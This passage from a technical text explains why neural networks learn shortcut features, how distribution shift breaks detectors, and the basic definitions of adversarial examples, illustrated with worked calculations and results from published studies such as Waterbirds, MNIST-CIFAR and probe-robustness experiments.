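Those eigenvalues are larger in magnitude than 0.8, and Neural LoFi, which keeps the first-order direction as well as the leading eigenvectors, would select the shortcut and both XOR features. Under gradient descent, however, the shortcut grows immediately, while the growth of the XOR features is delayed until the weights w have grown. This is because, in the approximate update Δw ≈ η(c₀u + c₁Cw), the first term has its full strength from the first step, but the second contains w, which starts close to zero.

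LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow this race to the end of training. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and it receives fresh random examples at every step. For one hidden unit, let s be the size of its weight on x₃, g the size of its weights along the XOR direction it needs, and θ the starting length of all its weights. With d inputs, and leaving out constants and powers of log d, an early training step changes them by

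Δs ≈ η(s + θ)  and  Δg ≲ η(g + θ/√d)

Both quantities grow geometrically, but with d inputs the constant push on the shortcut is √d times as large. For 10,000 inputs, it is 100 times as large.

Training then passes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** lasts on the order of √(log d / d)/η steps, which is very short. A unit may begin with a positive readout weight and a negative weight on x₃, so that it pushes the output the wrong way. This phase brings the two signs into agreement in every unit.
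- **Phase Ib** lasts on the order of log log d/η steps. The weights on x₃ grow geometrically until the sign of the network's output equals x₃ on almost every input.
- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The shortcut grows more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

The slowdown in Phase II comes from the logistic loss, under which each example affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^γ). The margin γ is the network's output multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the answer is right. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and less than 0.007 at a margin of 5. Majority-group examples, which the shortcut already gets right by a wide margin, therefore contribute almost nothing. Minority examples have large negative margins and each contributes strongly, but there are few of them.

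A second effect hinders learning XOR in particular. A ReLU unit can contribute to XOR only if x₁ and x₂ help determine whether it is on. This is because a unit that stays on computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ correlates with the label. Once x₃ has a large weight, it alone determines whether the unit is on.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with high probability, the trained network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where d is the number of inputs and C is a large constant. As d grows, these bounds approach 100% and 0%. The network sees about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure.

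The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, which means that the minority's share of the data must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A fixed share, such as 10%, does not qualify. The condition matters only in Phase II, where the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to

1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

Here γ is the average margin that the shortcut produces. The shortcut's weight stops growing when γ reaches γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 for λ = 0.01. Beyond that point the minority examples outweigh the majority ones, so the shortcut's weight shrinks and the network can start to learn XOR.

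For constant λ the findings are preliminary. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, several units learned XOR around step 500 when λ was large enough. The hidden units divided into those that computed XOR and those that tracked x₃, and the network never lost the shortcut entirely. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a single idealised unit, in which XOR overtakes the shortcut after about

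τ = ln(√γ*/g₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*)

Time is in units of 1/η steps, and g₀ is the strength of the XOR weights when the shortcut stops growing. If g₀ is 0.001, the formula gives a wait of 18 for λ = 0.1, 84 for λ = 0.01 and 571 for λ = 0.001. Cutting the minority from 10% of the data to 0.1% therefore makes the wait about 31 times as long. The formula leaves out interactions between units, and the theory covers only two-layer networks with inputs of ±1, one shortcut and one genuine signal.

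### The cost of a rule in bits

A different approach leaves out the steps of training and compares finished rules. Suppose that two people have the same N inputs, and one of them has to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. She can first send a rule for predicting labels and then send the corrections. A longer rule costs more to send but may need fewer corrections. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that trained networks end up with roughly the rule that minimises the total:

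cost = model bits + N × excess bits per example

The model bits are the length of the rule. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the rule gives that label. The excess is how many more bits this takes, on average, than would be needed with the best possible predictions.

The following comparison of three rules uses invented numbers. The shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example. A robust rule, which uses the causal feature, takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. An environment-dependent rule identifies the source of each example, such as a hospital or a camera, and applies the regularities of that source. It takes 10,000 bits and has no excess.

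| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 180,000 | 54,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 |

The shortcut needs the fewest bits below 3,600 examples. It starts with a 900-bit advantage over the robust rule and loses 0.25 bits of that advantage with each example. The robust rule needs the fewest bits between 3,600 and 180,000 examples. Above 180,000, the rule that needs the fewest bits predicts the training sources perfectly but may fail on a new source.

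Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from how quickly a network learns it, because the length can't be determined directly from the network's weights. They train networks on larger and larger samples and add up the extra loss on new examples before performance levels off. A rule is simple by this measure if a network learns it from few examples.

Tests of the theory used a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits colored red or green. Networks had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In the first experiment, the color matched the label 75% of the time and the digit's shape always did. Encoding the labels with a color rule then takes about 0.81 excess bits per label, while a perfect shape rule takes none. Networks relied on color when they had little training data and on shape when they had more.

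In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using only shape could reach at most 85% accuracy. Color alone didn't predict the label, because it had opposite meanings in two equally common environments. But each image also had a watermark, a column of pixels in one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and therefore what the color meant. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they relied on the watermark instead.

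Across many such settings, the predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, but only within a narrow range. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units each. The theory also considered only rules that use separate features, whereas the networks mixed features near the switching points and switched gradually.

### More data and larger models

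Whether a larger training set removes a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose the robust rule is always right and takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, it needs 0.47 extra bits per label, so the robust rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,900 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, that takes about 11,100 examples. If the shortcut is always right, as in MNIST-CIFAR, the robust rule never gives the shorter description, however many images of the same kind are added. Adding examples from new sources, where the shortcut fails more often, reduces the number needed before the network switches to the robust rule. The watermark experiment shows that more data from the old sources can move a network past the robust rule to a different one.

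Networks can also learn poor features from large real datasets. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied six types of image in which fine texture carries much of the information, including tissue samples, textiles and AI-generated pictures. In datasets of 10,000 to 350,000 images, the networks based most of their decisions on the lowest frequencies, the smooth variation across an image that comes from shading or the camera. Removing those frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on images from the same source and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, so the finer detail was the better predictor. On CIFAR-10, where objects have recognisable shapes, the gain was only 0.6%.

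Şirin and colleagues found the same shortcuts in some large pretrained models. Others largely avoided them but needed much more computation. Shah and colleagues tried ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, and adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs to the training set. Neither method reliably made networks use the complex features, and an ensemble still depends on the digit if all its networks do.

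In his thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) compares size with variety by training ten small image networks and one network four times as wide, which has roughly sixteen times as many weights as each small one. A linear readout fitted to the ten small networks' combined representations reached 29.8% accuracy on a related task, compared with 25.1% for one fitted to the wide network's representation. The experiment shows that useful features were missing or hard to read in the single large network, though it doesn't show that this network used a shortcut.

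### Present but underweighted

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues examined this on the Waterbirds dataset. They varied how often bird and background matched in training, then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the birds against plain grey.

| Match between bird and background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
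|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the backgrounds were removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds had good bird features. In the first section's terms, the bird information was both recoverable and used, but the network did badly on ordinary images because its readout gave the background more weight. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so some of their bird features may have existed before they were trained on Waterbirds.

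If the problem is in the readout's weights, refitting the readout should be enough to fix it. In the XOR task, for example, the last layer might contain x₃ and a second activation q that equals the correct label. If the readout is 3x₃ + q, a minority example with y = +1 and x₃ = −1 gets a score of −2, which has the wrong sign. Suppose the readout is then refitted, with the encoder unchanged, on examples where x₃ matches the label half the time. E[y x₃] is zero on those examples, so the fit gives x₃ no weight, and q alone classifies every example correctly.

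**Last-layer retraining**, which Kirichenko and colleagues call Deep Feature Reweighting, starts with a network trained in the ordinary way and fits a new linear readout on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method matched or beat the best existing ones on standard benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. Refitting on the original training images instead of held-out ones worked considerably less well.

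The researchers then returned to MNIST-CIFAR, using networks without pretraining and digits that matched the vehicle in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest, and a new readout did not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. At 99% and 95%, the new readout came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the vehicles alone, so one mismatch in a hundred images was enough for the vehicle feature to form. When the bottom half held something easier than a vehicle, such as another digit or a piece of clothing, a new readout recovered it well even at 100%.

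The split between XOR units and shortcut units in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations fits these results and suggests that last-layer retraining works by giving more weight to the units that carry the genuine signal. Their theorem also suggests that retraining should fail when λ is very small, because the XOR weights barely grow and there is little signal for a new readout to use.

In 2026, Yunis returned to the perfectly correlated version with a method that changes the encoder. After training a network, he identified the three strongest directions in each layer's weights. He then trained a new network that could not use those directions, and repeated this over many rounds. In the first round, exchanging the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while exchanging the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, exchanging the vehicles produced error rates above 60%, so these networks depended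 on the vehicle. Their error on normal images also rose, because the vehicle is harder to recognise than the digit.

The method did not carry over to larger image networks, where the combined representations reached 30.4% on the related task, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the new networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Related methods also did not outperform plain ensembles on language models.

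### What the remedies require

Last-layer retraining does not change the encoder. **Group reweighting** is applied earlier, while the whole network trains, and gives minority examples more weight in the loss. In the XOR task with λ = 0.1, counting each minority example nine times makes the first-order correlation 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0, which removes the shortcut's early advantage in training. In Waterbirds, the four groups have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. Giving the groups equal weight makes each image in the smallest group count about 62 times as much as one in the largest. Discarding images to equalise the groups instead leaves only 224. With so few distinct examples, a network can memorise the minority images rather than learn from them.

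Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives the most weight during training to the group with the highest current loss. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), it raised accuracy on the Waterbirds minority groups from 60% to 83%, but required a group label for every training image. When only some images had group labels, the paper's best method scored 18 points lower.

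Another method, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels in training. It trains a first network briefly, treats the examples that network gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority group, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports that this raised worst-group accuracy from 44.89% to 79.71%, while average accuracy on the training mix fell from 95.33% to 87.78%. The method assumes that the first network has learned the shortcut and little else. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis implies that the first network must train at least until the end of Phase I, because its earlier errors may be largely unrelated to the shortcut.

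The remedies differ in how much someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand:

| Remedy | Knowledge of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Group reweighting and group DRO | What it is, and its value in every training example |
| Last-layer retraining | What it is, and its value in a smaller held-out set that contains mismatches |
| Just Train Twice | Its value in a validation set used to choose settings |
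| Removing low frequencies | That it lies in the smooth variation across the image |
| Blocking the strongest directions | None during training, but choosing which network to use takes examples that break the shortcut |

Blocking directions has the fewest requirements, but it can only produce networks that use different features. It cannot identify which feature makes the label true. That requires either an understanding of the task or examples in which the features predict different labels.

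Group labels can also be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several methods after changing the make-up of the minority groups, for instance the mix of bird species on the unusual background. The group labels were still correct, but the minority images in the training data no longer resembled the test images. Last-layer retraining lost much of its worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST. Another method, which had slightly outperformed the paper's own on the original data, dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

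## What breaks when the data change

**Distribution shift** is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The experiments that exposed shortcut features deliberately changed one thing, such as the background behind a bird, whereas a deployed detector's data change without anyone choosing how. The effect of a shift depends on what changed and which part of the detector relied on it.

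### Three kinds of shift

Write P(x, y) for how often the input x occurs together with the label y. There are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how common an input is, P(y) is how common a class is, P(y|x) is the chance that a given input belongs to a class, and P(x|y) is how common an input is within a class.

- **Covariate shift** changes P(x) but not P(y|x). When a company's programmers move to a new compiler, their harmless programs consist of different bytes, but the chance that any particular file is malicious stays the same.
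- **Label shift** changes P(y) but not P(x|y). A malware detector may train on a collection that is half malicious and then scan a mail server where one attachment in a thousand is. Each class looks the same as before, in different proportions.
- **Concept shift** changes P(y|x) by more than a new mix of classes would explain. A program for controlling computers remotely may point to the IT department at work until criminals adopt the same program, after which it often points to an intrusion.

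The definitions of data shift hold different quantities fixed. A pure label shift changes the proportion of malicious files but not how common each feature is within a class, so it also changes the probability that a file with a given feature is malicious. Suppose 60% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones are packed. If half of all files are malicious, 92% of packed files are malicious. If one file in a thousand is malicious, 1.2% of packed files are.

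A single deployment usually changes all three distributions. A hospital that buys a malware detector runs medical software that the vendor never collected, which changes P(x). Malware makes up a far smaller share of the hospital's files than of the vendor's collection, which changes P(y). The hospital may also forbid remote-control tools that the vendor labelled harmless, which changes P(y|x). The three also change together over time, because a new wave of malware brings new files, raises the share of malware and changes what familiar features indicate.

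### Three places of failure

A detector computes a representation, turns it into a score and compares the score with a threshold. A shift in the data can make any of these steps fail, so knowing the kind of shift is not enough to determine what to repair. The encoder may no longer separate the classes, the readout that computes the score may rely on a relation between features and labels that no longer holds, or the threshold may be wrong for the new data.

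Suppose an encoder has two outputs, and in training it gives every harmless file the representation (0, 0) and every malicious file (2, 0). The readout is the first number, and the detector raises an alarm when it is above 1. In all three cases below, the representation of harmless files has moved to (2, 0), so every harmless file sets off an alarm.

| New malicious files | Old score, harmless and malicious | Repair |
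|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 and 4 | Move the threshold to 3 |
| (2, 3) | 2 and 2 | Refit the readout, which can use the second number |
| (2, 0) | 2 and 2 | Change the encoder |

To tell the cases apart, an engineer collects labelled examples of the new data, refits one part at a time on some of them and measures the result on the rest. If a new threshold alone restores the old balance of missed attacks and false alarms, the encoder and the readout were sound. If it doesn't, the engineer keeps the encoder and refits the readout. If performance then recovers, the information was still in the representation. If it stays low, the problem is probably in the encoder.

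That last conclusion is the least certain, because a more complex readout might still extract the information, or there may be too few new examples to fit even a simple one. Retraining the whole network on the new data is a useful comparison. If that also fails, the inputs themselves may not contain enough information to separate the classes.

Last-layer retraining, described in the previous section, uses the same operation as a remedy. It worked on Waterbirds, so the fault there was in the readout. It failed on the perfectly matched digits and vehicles, which suggests that the encoder was at fault in that case.

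### The same detector with fewer attacks

Under a pure label shift the representation and the score of every input stay the same, but the alarms become less trustworthy. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are genuine is

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π))

For 100,000 inputs, this gives:

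| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| One in a thousand | 95 | 999 | 9% |

If one input in a thousand is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 100,000 for 99% of alarms to be genuine again.

People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and ignore the base rate, which is how common the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this argument to computer security. Its example is a small UNIX installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught all of these records would still need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two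 thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine.

The detection rate matters much less than the false-positive rate in this calculation. If the detection rate drops from 100% to 70% and the false-positive rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that are genuine only falls from about 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of an intrusion detector, and that an operator who receives mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them all. He acknowledged that his intrusion rates were assumptions. The result also depends on the unit of counting, because a system that scores whole sessions instead of single log records makes fewer decisions a day and can tolerate a higher false-positive rate.

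If the scores are accurate probabilities and only the mix of classes has changed, a simple correction adjusts them. It multiplies the odds of an attack by the new odds of the class and divides by the old:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, a score of 0.9 means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. If only one input in a thousand is an attack after deployment, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong, the original score must now exceed 0.999. With the threshold that high, the detector misses some real attacks.

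A detector can also rank inputs well and still raise too many alarms. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it does not depend on where the alarm threshold is set. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe on OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The probe was meant to recognise the steps shortly before the robot fails at a task.

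When a black rectangle hid part of the image, the probe ranked the steps of failed runs with an AUROC of 0.972. The researchers set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from undisturbed runs, but the probe still gave 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, covering 2.63% of the steps. A small rate per step adds up over a long run, as it does over Axelsson's million log records. The AUROC is probably inflated, because the fitting and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed.

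On images from a shaking camera, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.689. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the probe's ranking of the images got worse. Mahato and Ren did not refit the probe on these images, so it is unclear whether the probe or the encoder caused the drop.

### A readout that no longer fits

The experiments in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) can separate the two. The paper studies probes that estimate from a language model's activations whether its answer is correct. These probes share a design with many security detectors, though they are not security detectors themselves. In this design, another network is the encoder and the probe is the readout.

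The researchers trained over 2,000 probes, mainly on the models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested them on four question-answering and two summarisation datasets. For each test set, they varied where the probe's training data came from, ranging from the same dataset to a single dataset for a different task, and always used 1,800 training examples.

Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, shows how well a probe sorts answers from reliable to unreliable. It removes answers, starting with those the probe ranks least reliable, and tracks the average correctness of the rest. Random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. The results below are for Llama, averaged over three datasets with short answers. The baseline, which requires no training, is the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

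| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Within each column of the table, the language model and test questions are the same, so comparing the scores shows the effect of refitting only the probe. The activations contained the information in both cases, but the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 after training on one dataset for another task and 0.63 after training on data like the test set.

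Stacey and colleagues looked for the cause with a highly simplified linear readout that reduces the activations to two dimensions. When the readout was fitted to summarisation data, its predictions had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.55 on that data but only 0.27 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When it was fitted to TriviaQA's training data, the correlation on TriviaQA was 0.54. The researchers conclude that the information is still present after the shift, but its relation to correctness appears to change. This is plausible because a correct summary agrees with a text given to the model, while a correct trivia answer usually depends on recall.

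More data from the old source did not reliably help. In a smaller version of the experiment, probes trained on a different task scored 0.30 with the usual amount of data, 0.17 with twice as much and 0.32 with four times as much. Most results come from a single training run, and five repetitions of this test gave a standard deviation of 0.05, so small differences between scores mean little.

The size of the loss also depends on how the answers are graded. The main results use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When GPT-5 graded the answers instead, the middle-layer probe fell less, from 0.68 to 0.45. A change of task also tends to change the subject, the difficulty and the length of the answers, and how much each contributes to the loss cannot be determined from the experiment.

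### Models that differ only after the shift

Some of the choices that mattered most in these experiments made almost no difference on familiar data. For example, a probe can read the average activation over all the words of an answer or only the activation at the last word. Averaged over both language models, the first version scored 0.58 on familiar data and the second scored 0.57. On a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have had little reason to choose the average activation.

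D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Suppose two activations, z₁ and z₂, are always equal in data from that source. The readouts 0.9z₁ + 0.1z₂ and 0.1z₁ + 0.9z₂ give identical scores to every training and test example. For a new input with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, they give 0.8 and −0.8.

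Underspecification differs from the Waterbirds problem, in which the shortcut gives the wrong label for some training images. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "structural failure" only for cases where the best predictor on the training source has to use a misleading feature. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information outside the image, so ignoring them would lower accuracy in training. Identically trained models should share a defect of this kind, whereas under underspecification their defects can differ.

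The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on JFT-300M, a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
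|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied 24 times as much. Ranking the copies by accuracy on ordinary images did not help identify which ones were more accurate on corrupted images.

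In a medical test, ten networks for diagnosing eye disease differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Two of them gave similarly accurate probabilities on images from four familiar camera types, but their accuracy clearly differed on a fifth. Two copies of a security detector that differed in this way could produce very different numbers of false alarms at a new site, even with the same threshold and the same test results.

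### What broad pretraining adds

The comparison of ResNet-50 with BiT is also evidence that broad pretraining helps. BiT's lead was 10 points on ordinary images, 26 on ObjectNet, and between 36 and 42 on pixelated, blurred and contrast-changed images. BiT is also a larger network, so the pretraining data may not account for the whole gain. Copies of BiT still differed from one another, with a standard deviation about twenty times as large on contrast-changed images as on ordinary ones. D'Amour and colleagues found related differences in BERT, whose reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

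More recent measurements point to similar limits. OpenVLA combines two pretrained image encoders with a language model of 7 billion weights. In Mahato and Ren's experiments, it succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image. A change of color caused no failures, so the effect depends heavily on the type of shift. All the runs used one random seed and five tasks, and the rectangle may have hidden things the robot needed to see. Stacey and colleagues' results from the same year show that an encoder with very broad pretraining can keep the relevant information while a readout trained on one narrow task decodes it incorrectly on another.

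Fine-tuning can also damage the features learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this with linear networks. A version with two inputs can be solved by hand. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Pretraining has found the ideal values, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The readout multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is 0.

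If training adjusts only the readout, v rises to 1 and the network is right on every possible input. Fine-tuning adjusts b₁ and b₂ too. The gradient for b₂ contains the factor x₂, which is always 0 here, so b₂ stays at 1. Meanwhile b₁ and v grow until their product is 1 and the training error disappears. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1 throughout, and these two conditions give b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The network now computes

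0.79 × (1.27x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 0.79x₂

The fine-tuned model fits the training data exactly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Refitting the readout can't correct this error because fine-tuning has moved its source to the encoder, and x₁ now needs v = 0.79 while x₂ needs v = 1.

Kumar and colleagues call this **feature distortion**. They suggest fitting the readout first and fine-tuning the whole network afterwards. In the example, v is then already 1 when fine-tuning begins, the error is zero and nothing moves. They compared the three approaches on image tasks with ten different shifts:

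| Method | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only a new readout scored 79.7%. The activations changed as the theory predicts. On a set of animal images, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar inputs farther than those of shifted inputs, and fitting the readout before fine-tuning made both movements more than ten times smaller. Stopping the training early did not remove the problem, even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose when to stop.

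The advantage of freezing the encoder depends on good pretrained features and a large shift in the data. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the original test set, with 92.3% accuracy against 82.7% for the frozen encoder. It could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker. This would apply to a malware encoder that had not learned in pretraining to represent the program fragments that indicate malware, since a frozen encoder can't learn missing features.

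### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A detector would be safer if its scores became uncertain whenever an input was unlike the training data. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because the loss constrains scores only on the training examples.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that many networks make highly confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. Scaling up almost any input eventually moves it into a region that extends forever, where the gap between the leading class's output and the others grows linearly with the scaling factor.

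With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the difference between the two outputs. If m is 2 at some distance, the confidence is 88%. At ten times that distance, m is about 20 and the confidence is within about two parts in a billion of 100%. Dividing all outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the network reaches the same confidence at a greater distance.

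The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, and so are MalConv's inputs, because its embedding table has a finite number of rows. Hand-designed features such as file sizes and counts have no natural bound. Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on noise images within the permitted range, which they reduced by adding noise to the training set and penalising confident predictions on it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a suitable form prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, because the extra class outweighs the original ones there.

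However, an unfamiliar file can have almost the same representation as a familiar one if the encoder does not capture what is new about it. The two files then get almost the same score, and no method that works only on the representation can tell them apart. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) connects this with the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that such methods recognise a new kind of object by the absence of familiar features. They consistently miss anomalies that consist of a new feature the pretrained encoder captures poorly.

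Some of the missing information may be lost only at the readout. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small readout weights suppress features that don't help separate the known classes but could help recognise an unknown one. Their method compares the features before and after the weights scale them, and it outperformed earlier methods with several types of network. It can't recover information the encoder has discarded.

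*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more basic objection, which is that these methods test whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain prediction, not whether it comes from a new source. The paper concludes that some errors are unavoidable, because the methods can miss inputs from a new source that have ordinary features and flag inputs from the old source that have rare ones. It adds that usually only a few dimensions of a representation are informative about novelty, and that a model generally can't identify them without examples of the new data.

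Even a perfect test for unfamiliarity would not be an attack detector. Most new files on an ordinary computer are harmless updates and programs, so Axelsson's calculation also applies to novelty alarms. Such a test is more useful for deciding how far to trust another score.

Stacey and colleagues tried this with their probes. They measured how far each answer's activations lay from the probe's training data, and gave more weight to the model's own answer probability as the distance grew. Beyond the middle of the range of training distances, the probe had no influence. On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than either method alone. Under the three largest shifts, it scored 0.57, the same as the answer probability alone. On long answers, where that probability was no better than chance, the combination scored 0.20 on familiar data, compared with 0.32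 for the probe alone.

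## Why small deliberate changes to an input can fool a network

A change chosen to fool a particular network can work even if it is far smaller than the changes in the previous section, which were not aimed at any network. RobustBench, a public ranking of image networks by their resistance to attack, lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy drops to 0.0% when an attacker can change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

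An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model errs although the true class is unchanged. For a classifier f and an input x that it classifies correctly, the altered input is

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The list of changes δ is the **perturbation**, and ε is the **perturbation budget**. An attack is **targeted** if it aims to produce one particular wrong class and **untargeted** if any wrong class will do. **Robust accuracy** is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker can apply any perturbation within the budget to each one.

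The budget depends on how one measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets a color value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives δ an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for these images.

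Keeping a change within a small budget is an imperfect way to ensure that the true class stays the same. Some changes exceed the budget but still leave the class obvious to a person. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an attack that can reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting the hue and saturation of images but not their brightness.

### Many small changes in one direction

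The simplest case is a linear score, s = w · x. After the perturbation, the score is

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

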